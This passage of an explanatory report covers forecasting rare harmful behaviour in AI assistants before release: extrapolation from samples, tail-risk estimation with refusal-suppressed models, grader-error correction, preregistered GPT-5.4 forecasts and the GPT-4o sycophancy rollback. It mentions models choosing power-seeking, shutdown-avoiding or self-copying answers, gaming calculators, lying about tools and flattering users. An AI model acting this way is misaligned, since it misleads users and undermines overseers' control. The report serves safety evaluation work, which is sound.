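Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. They had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 requests for each substance. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these requests to forecast results for up to 90,000 others, or up to 500,000 when they drew requests repeatedly. To save computing time, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or keyword. They compared the method, which fits a line to the top ten scores, with fitting a bell curve to all the scores.

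| Quantity forecast | Typical error, top-ten line | Typical error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst request | 50× | 250× |
| Chance of at least one harmful output (from 1,000 requests) | 20× | 320× |
| Share of requests above a chosen probability | 6–7× | 2,000–11,000× |

The line did much better, but its errors were still large. Its forecast for the worst request was within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and some of the other forecasts were probably wrong by factors of thousands. It underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve, so it is the safer of the two. Errors were much smaller, about 1.5×, in a test on Claude 3.5 Haiku that sampled full replies, though the probabilities there seem to have been much higher.

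The researchers also tried 100,000 system prompts for ordinary jobs such as sales and medical assistance. They forecast how often a prompt would lead Claude to choose answers that involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. When no prompt in the sample had made such an answer more likely than not, forecasts of the share of prompts that would do so were typically off by a factor of about 11. These were multiple-choice questions, so the results may not carry over to open conversations.

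All the tests drew the sample and the deployment from the same distribution. The method allows for more requests of the same kind but not for different users, so the schools developer should extrapolate from the 400 pilot inputs rather than from the logs. Jones and colleagues tested extrapolations of up to about a thousandfold, and going from 400 inputs to 100,000 would be within that range. But the forecast would depend on only ten pupils' inputs, and a different pilot might give quite different results.

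### Measuring very small probabilities

Estimating an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 by brute force takes tens of thousands of replies to a single request. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced that cost by oversampling harmful replies instead of risky requests. They altered a model's internal activity to make it less likely to refuse, generated k replies from the altered model, and corrected for the change:

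P̂(harm) = (1/k) Σᵢ [p_original(xᵢ) / p_altered(xᵢ)] × hᵢ

Here xᵢ is a reply, and hᵢ is 1 if a judge model labels it harmful and 0 otherwise. The same kind of ratio makes off-policy evaluation fail on long replies. The researchers limit the problem by blending the two models' probabilities, or by letting the altered model write only the first few tokens and the original model write the rest, so that each of the later tokens has a ratio of 1.

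The estimates generally agreed with brute-force results on five small open models and needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies. The method requires access to the model's weights, which most outside auditors don't have for commercial models.

The same study shows that testing each request only once can miss rare harmful answers. When Llama-3.1-8B answered 313 harmful requests once each, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Some of that increase could come from errors by the judge, since a judge that wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000 would flag 63% of requests at least once even if every reply were safe.

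Wording had a large effect. The researchers had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful reply was about 1 in 8 million. The highest estimate among the rewordings was 28%. This matters when the users change, because pupils may phrase a request differently from the adults in the logs. A developer who grouped requests by meaning could treat the original and the reworded request as the same input and miss nearly all the risk.

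Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict the worst case among unseen requests. If F(τ) is the share of requests whose probability of harm is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. If 0.1% of requests are above τ, a thousand new requests have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. The predictions were accurate when the researchers estimated F from 30% of the reworded requests and tested the predictions on the other 70%. This was an easy test, since a random split would put different wordings of the same request in both sets.

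*Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* describes a simpler approach that blends a model, Qwen 3 4B, with a copy that no longer refuses requests. As the blend moves towards the original, the logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly in a straight line. If the rate were 10%, 1% and 0.1% at three equally spaced blends, the forecast for the next would be 0.01%. The developer has to assume that the line continues where there are too few cases to check it.

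Other methods break a rare event into a chain of more common ones. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use this idea to estimate how often a model produces extremely long or repetitive replies. Suppose 10% of prompts lead to replies of over 1,000 tokens, 10% of those prompts lead to over 3,000, and 10% of those lead to over 10,000. The chance of exceeding 10,000 is then 0.1³, or 0.1%. At each stage, the method makes small changes to the prompts with the most extreme replies so far and keeps the changed prompts whose replies still pass the threshold. It needs only the model's replies, so it works on commercial models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

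However, the prompts are artificial strings of tokens that the method builds from random numbers. Eshra and colleagues say their probabilities are for comparing models under controlled conditions and don't estimate how often a behaviour will occur in real use. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also multiplies conditional probabilities, to estimate the probability of events as rare as one in a billion, but only for a single output token.

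### Inputs that no logged user has sent

None of these methods can estimate how often a failure will happen if its trigger is absent from the sample. In the rule for zero cases, a missing kind of input has infinite weight, so the logs put no limit on how often the behaviour occurs with that input. Suppose the logs contain no images, but pupils can photograph their worksheets and photographs will make up 5% of requests. The logs can't rule out that the assistant will misbehave on every photograph, which would add 5,000 cases per 100,000 replies.

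Williams and colleagues acknowledge that even oversampling with a correction would not be enough when a model's new abilities create risks that old prefixes don't bring out. The method would miss newly invented attacks for the same reason.

Developers can search for rare failures by writing or optimising prompts to provoke them. Jones and colleagues note that this can find failures too rare to matter, and can miss others by trying the wrong kinds of prompt.

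## Scoring the forecast and releasing in stages

The same logs give three forecasts for schools: 145 per 100,000 if nothing changes, 317.5 after reweighting for topic, and 617.5 if the rate depends on age. Once the developer has seen the real rate, it could easily claim that the closest figure was its forecast all along. To make the forecast checkable, the developer has to commit to one figure and a way of judging it before seeing any outcomes. Researchers call this preregistration and usually file the plan with a service that records the date.

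### What to fix in advance

| What to fix | Example for schools | What could go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Population | All replies to pupils in the 200 schools that have signed up | The developer later drops a school with awkward results |
| Behaviours | Presenting an invented fact as true, and every other behaviour on a fixed list | The report covers only the forecasts that did well |
| Grader | Model version, rubric, settings and a plan for human checks | A revised rubric changes the rate |
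| Time window | The second and third weeks after each school starts | The developer picks the weeks that fit best |
| Forecast | 317.5 per 100,000, with a 90% range of 176 to 572 | A vague forecast can't be wrong |
| Baseline | The logs' rate of 145, and any other simple rule the forecast should beat | A weak comparison makes the forecast look good |
| Scoring rule | The formula, and how to combine the behaviours | The developer chooses the most flattering formula |

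Ranges need their own check. If the developer gives 90% ranges for 20 behaviours, about 18 of them should contain the observed rate.

### Two ways to score a forecast

Multiplicative error is easy to understand. If the true rate is 100, forecasts of 50 and 200 are both wrong by a factor of two. But the ratio breaks down when either rate is zero, so Williams and colleagues add half a case to each count and one to the number of replies before calculating it. They also consider it poorly suited to statistical tests, and used a binomial log-likelihood score for those. If the grader flags K of N replies and the forecast was p, the score is

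L(p) = −[(K/N) × ln p + (1 − K/N) × ln(1 − p)]

Lower scores are better. The scoring rule is proper, meaning that forecasting the true rate gets the best score on average, so forecasters gain nothing by announcing a figure they don't believe. A forecast of exactly zero gets an infinite penalty if a single case occurs.

Subtracting the score of a perfect forecast makes the result easier to interpret. For a rare behaviour with an observed rate q, the remaining penalty is approximately

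q × ln(q / p) − q + p

With a true rate of 100 per 100,000, the log score's penalty is about 19 for a forecast of 50 and 31 for a forecast of 200, in the same units. The log score therefore penalizes an overestimate more than an underestimate that is off by the same factor. A school worried about self-harm would probably want underestimates to be penalized more.

The two measures can also rank errors differently, as three of the GPT-5.4 forecasts show:

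| Behaviour | Forecast | Observed | Multiplicative error | Log-score penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 105 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× | 73 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5× | 2.5 |

When a forecast is wrong by a given factor, the log score's penalty is proportional to the observed rate. An average of log scores therefore mostly reflects the common behaviours, and a bad forecast for a rare one such as extremism hardly affects it. The developer should register both measures, report them for each behaviour, and decide in advance whether serious behaviours should count for more.

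### The GPT-5.4 forecasts

Williams and colleagues preregistered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 and compared them with two baselines. One was each behaviour's rate with GPT-5.2, and the other was its rate as estimated from Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's set of difficult prompts.

They report filing the first version on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. However, OpenAI dated the system card 5 March, and the measurement window, which was to open seven days after release, opened on 12 March. Both dates suggest a release on 5 March. Time zones may explain the discrepancy, and the filing came before the measurement window opened either way, but an outside judge should check such details.

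The team then made its replay more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, 25 days after the window had closed. They kept the behaviours, window, scoring rule and tests the same. They say that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April, but outsiders cannot verify this. The changes did not improve every forecast. For harassment, the April forecast of 36.5 per 100,000 was further from the observed rate of 63.4 than the 46.6 implied by the system card.

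After seeing the outcomes, the team found two mistakes, both in replay's favour. They had miscalculated the estimates from Challenging Prompts, and they had entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

| Version | Replay against "no change": better on | p | Replay against Challenging Prompts: better on | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
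| 20 April | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Final, after corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The p-values come from a sign-flip test. For each behaviour, the analyst subtracts the baseline's log score from replay's. If the two methods were equally good, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. The test counts how many of the possible combinations of signs favour replay at least as strongly as the real result. Nine behaviours give 512 combinations, so a count of 24 gives p = 24/512 = 0.047. The test treats the behaviours as independent, although a fault in the replay environment could affect several at once.

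In the final analysis, replay did not beat the assumption that nothing changes. Its total penalty over all 20 behaviours was 65 higher than that of "no change". The mistyped rate had made "no change" look much worse than it was, and correcting it accounts for essentially the whole shift in the average score since April. A few common behaviours dominate the final result. Compared with "no change", replay's penalty was 100 higher for fabricated facts and 57 higher for calculator hacking, but 97 lower for lying about tools. Based on the published rates, replay had a slightly lower median multiplicative error, at 1.47× against 1.53×.

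Replay kept its advantage over Challenging Prompts, but Williams and colleagues say the result is no longer confirmatory because they corrected the baseline after seeing the outcomes. The baseline was also crude, since they fitted a line to only three earlier models for each behaviour. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe replies to the prompts on non-violent wrongdoing, so the baseline predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the actual rate was 11.4. That behaviour and sexual content account for about three-quarters of replay's advantage.

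OpenAI's plain-language account calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts "pre-registered" without mentioning the revision or the corrections. A reader who saw only that account would think the evidence was stronger than it is.

### Why "no change" is hard to beat

Nine of the 20 rates changed by less than 1.5× between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so there was little change for replay to predict. The "no change" forecast also comes from real traffic with working tools, so it avoids the errors of an imperfect test environment.

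Replay did better on 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed by at least 1.5×, and on only 3 of the other 9. OpenAI emphasises the first group because large changes matter most for a release decision, but nobody knows before release which behaviours will be in that group. Measuring how often large predicted changes came true is more useful. The GPT-5.4 forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's real rates by a factor of at least 1.5 for eight behaviours. Five of these moved in the predicted direction and three in the opposite direction.

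"No change" should be a weaker baseline when the users are new, because the old rate reflects the previous users' mix of requests. If the rate in schools turns out to be 617.5 per 100,000, the log-score penalty will be 422 for the unchanged rate of 145 but only 111 for the reweighted forecast of 317.5, even though that forecast is too low by almost half. The GPT-5.4 study can't confirm that the baseline is weaker for new users, since it kept largely the same users.

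For the schools forecast, the reweighted rate and the rate among the most similar existing customers are fairer baselines, and both are easy to calculate. If an elaborate simulation of pupils can't beat them, the developer has little reason to use it.

### When grader error looks like a change in behaviour

Many of the grader's mistakes affect the forecast and the outcome equally when the users stay the same, but they may not when the users are new. For example, the grader might wrongly flag twice as many harmless replies in one language as in another, even though the true rate is 100 per 100,000 in both.

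| Per 100,000 replies | Language of the logs | New users' language |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 100 | 100 |
| Real cases flagged (90% sensitivity) | 90 | 90 |
| Harmless replies flagged (0.05% and 0.1%) | 50 | 100 |
| Observed rate | 140 | 190 |

The developer would see a 36% increase even though the assistant behaves identically in both languages.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that statisticians have used for medical tests since 1978:

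θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here θ is the true rate and p is the observed rate. Sensitivity, q₁, is the share of real cases that the grader flags, and specificity, q₀, is the share of harmless replies that it passes. For the logs, (0.0014 + 0.9995 − 1) / (0.9995 + 0.9 − 1) ≈ 0.001, which recovers the true rate of 100 per 100,000.

Lee and colleagues show that the formula, unlike several other corrections, still works when the behaviour becomes more or less common, as long as the grader's error rates stay the same. In this example the error rates change, so people have to label replies from the new users. If the developer applied the logs' error rates to the new language instead, the "corrected" rate would be 156, and the false increase would grow from 36% to 56%.

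Correcting for false flags takes a lot of labelling when the behaviour is rare. If the false-positive rate is 0.05%, a sample of 10,000 harmless replies would contain about five false flags, which leaves a standard error of about 25 per 100,000 in the corrected rate. Lee and colleagues' formula for dividing the labelling gives roughly 50 harmless replies for every real case.

It takes less work to have people check every flagged reply from both groups, without telling them which group it came from. In the example, checking 330 flagged replies would reveal about 90 real cases in each language, and the apparent difference would disappear. This check wouldn't find cases the grader missed. To look for those, the developer can have people label replies that the first grader didn't flag but a second grader with a lower threshold did. They can also add known cases in the new language and count how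 many the first grader catches.

A system may be unsafe even if a grader flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examined graders for AI agents that handle transactions, found that no correction can recover the true fault rate from an observed rate of zero. It also calculates that if a grader detects about 20% of faulty cases and reports faults in 10% of all cases, the true rate could be between 29% and 56%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable for weak graders, because it divides by a number that approaches zero.

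Small sets of human labels cause similar problems. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), with 48 labelled replies per group, the corrected difference between two groups could be anywhere from −15 to +20 percentage points. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) tested a GPT-5.4 grader on 164 labelled pairs and found a specificity of 96.8%. That may be adequate for a common outcome, but for a rare behaviour it would mean about 3,200 false flags per 100,000 replies. The researchers also assumed that the grader's error rates hold for comparisons between human reviewers, which the labelled set didn't include. They call this assumption plausible but untested.

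### A staged release

A pilot gives the developer real outcomes from the target population before most of that population uses the system. The developer should list the 200 schools that have signed up, draw 20 at random and record which of those refuse to take part.

The pilot has to be large enough to distinguish the forecast rate from one that would make the developer stop. Suppose the developer expects 317.5 flagged replies per 100,000, worries that the rate could be as high as 617.5, and will pause if it observes more than 450. The table assumes that clustering within schools triples the variance.

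| Replies in the pilot | Chance of pausing if the true rate is 317.5 | Chance of continuing if the true rate is 617.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 17% | 19% |
| 20,000 | 3% | 4% |
| 50,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% |

For this purpose, 20,000 replies would be enough. The developer should limit the number of checks in advance, because six independent checks, each with a 3% chance of a false alarm, would have a 17% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

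Serious behaviours need a stricter rule. One confirmed case of the assistant encouraging self-harm should stop the expansion until the developer understands the cause. Even if the pilot finds no cases in 20,000 replies, the true rate could still be 15 per 100,000, or higher with clustering, so the pilot can't replace targeted tests.

If the pilot stays below the limits, the developer can add 60 schools, again chosen at random, and then the remaining 120. Before each stage, it should register a new forecast based on the latest data and keep the old ones on record. It should also measure the rate again at the end of the first term, when pupils have had time to change what they ask for, and after any change to the model, tools or grader. A rate that is still rising from week to week is a reason to wait, even if it is below the limit.

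The plan should state who can stop the expansion and what figure would lead them to stop it. In the GPT-5.4 system card, OpenAI says it would have investigated further if replay had shown "more substantial deterioration" in the most safety-relevant categories. The card gives no threshold, so outsiders can't tell what result would have delayed the release.

### What early user feedback can miss

A pilot can also fail because it measures the wrong thing. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had generally done well in automated evaluations before release, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it.

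Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and the company decided to launch because of positive signals from users. It began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

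People often like being agreed with, so their approval was weak evidence that the model wasn't sycophantic. The update had also added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test used the same kind of ratings as one of its measures. The test may have partly rewarded the model for the tendency that training had strengthened. A slower rollout judged by those ratings would probably have continued. OpenAI also says it relied too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

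OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and promising to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good. It also planned an "alpha" phase in which interested users could try some models early. Volunteers can help find problems, but they aren't a random sample of users, so the rate of problems among them may differ from the rate among all users.

In the schools pilot, pupils might give high ratings to an assistant that writes their essays for them, so the developer should grade a random sample of replies for each behaviour on its list, regardless of the ratings. Teachers and other experienced reviewers should also read some complete conversations and be able to pause the expansion if they find a problem that no grader covers.

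### Checklist for judging someone else's forecast

- Timing: did the forecaster file the forecast before anyone could see the outcomes, and are all later versions and corrections public?
- Type of change: does the evidence of accuracy come from a change of users or only from a change of model?
- Population: which users and conversations did the forecaster leave out, and how common are they in the target population?
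- Unit: is the rate per reply, per conversation or per person, and does it count replies that other safety systems would block?
- Baseline: does the forecast beat the old rate reweighted for the new mix, across all behaviours and not only those that changed?
- Score: do the results hold under both multiplicative error and the log score, or do one or two behaviours decide them?
- Grader: how many replies from the new users did people label, and did the error rates differ from those in the logs?
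- Range: does it allow for differences between populations as well as sampling error, and how often did earlier ranges contain the outcome?
- Pilot: did the developer choose participants at random, who refused, and did the pilot last long enough for habits to settle?
- Stopping rule: what result would have halted the release, and who had the authority to halt it?
- Unmeasured problems: what worried the people who used the system, and did any grader test for it?
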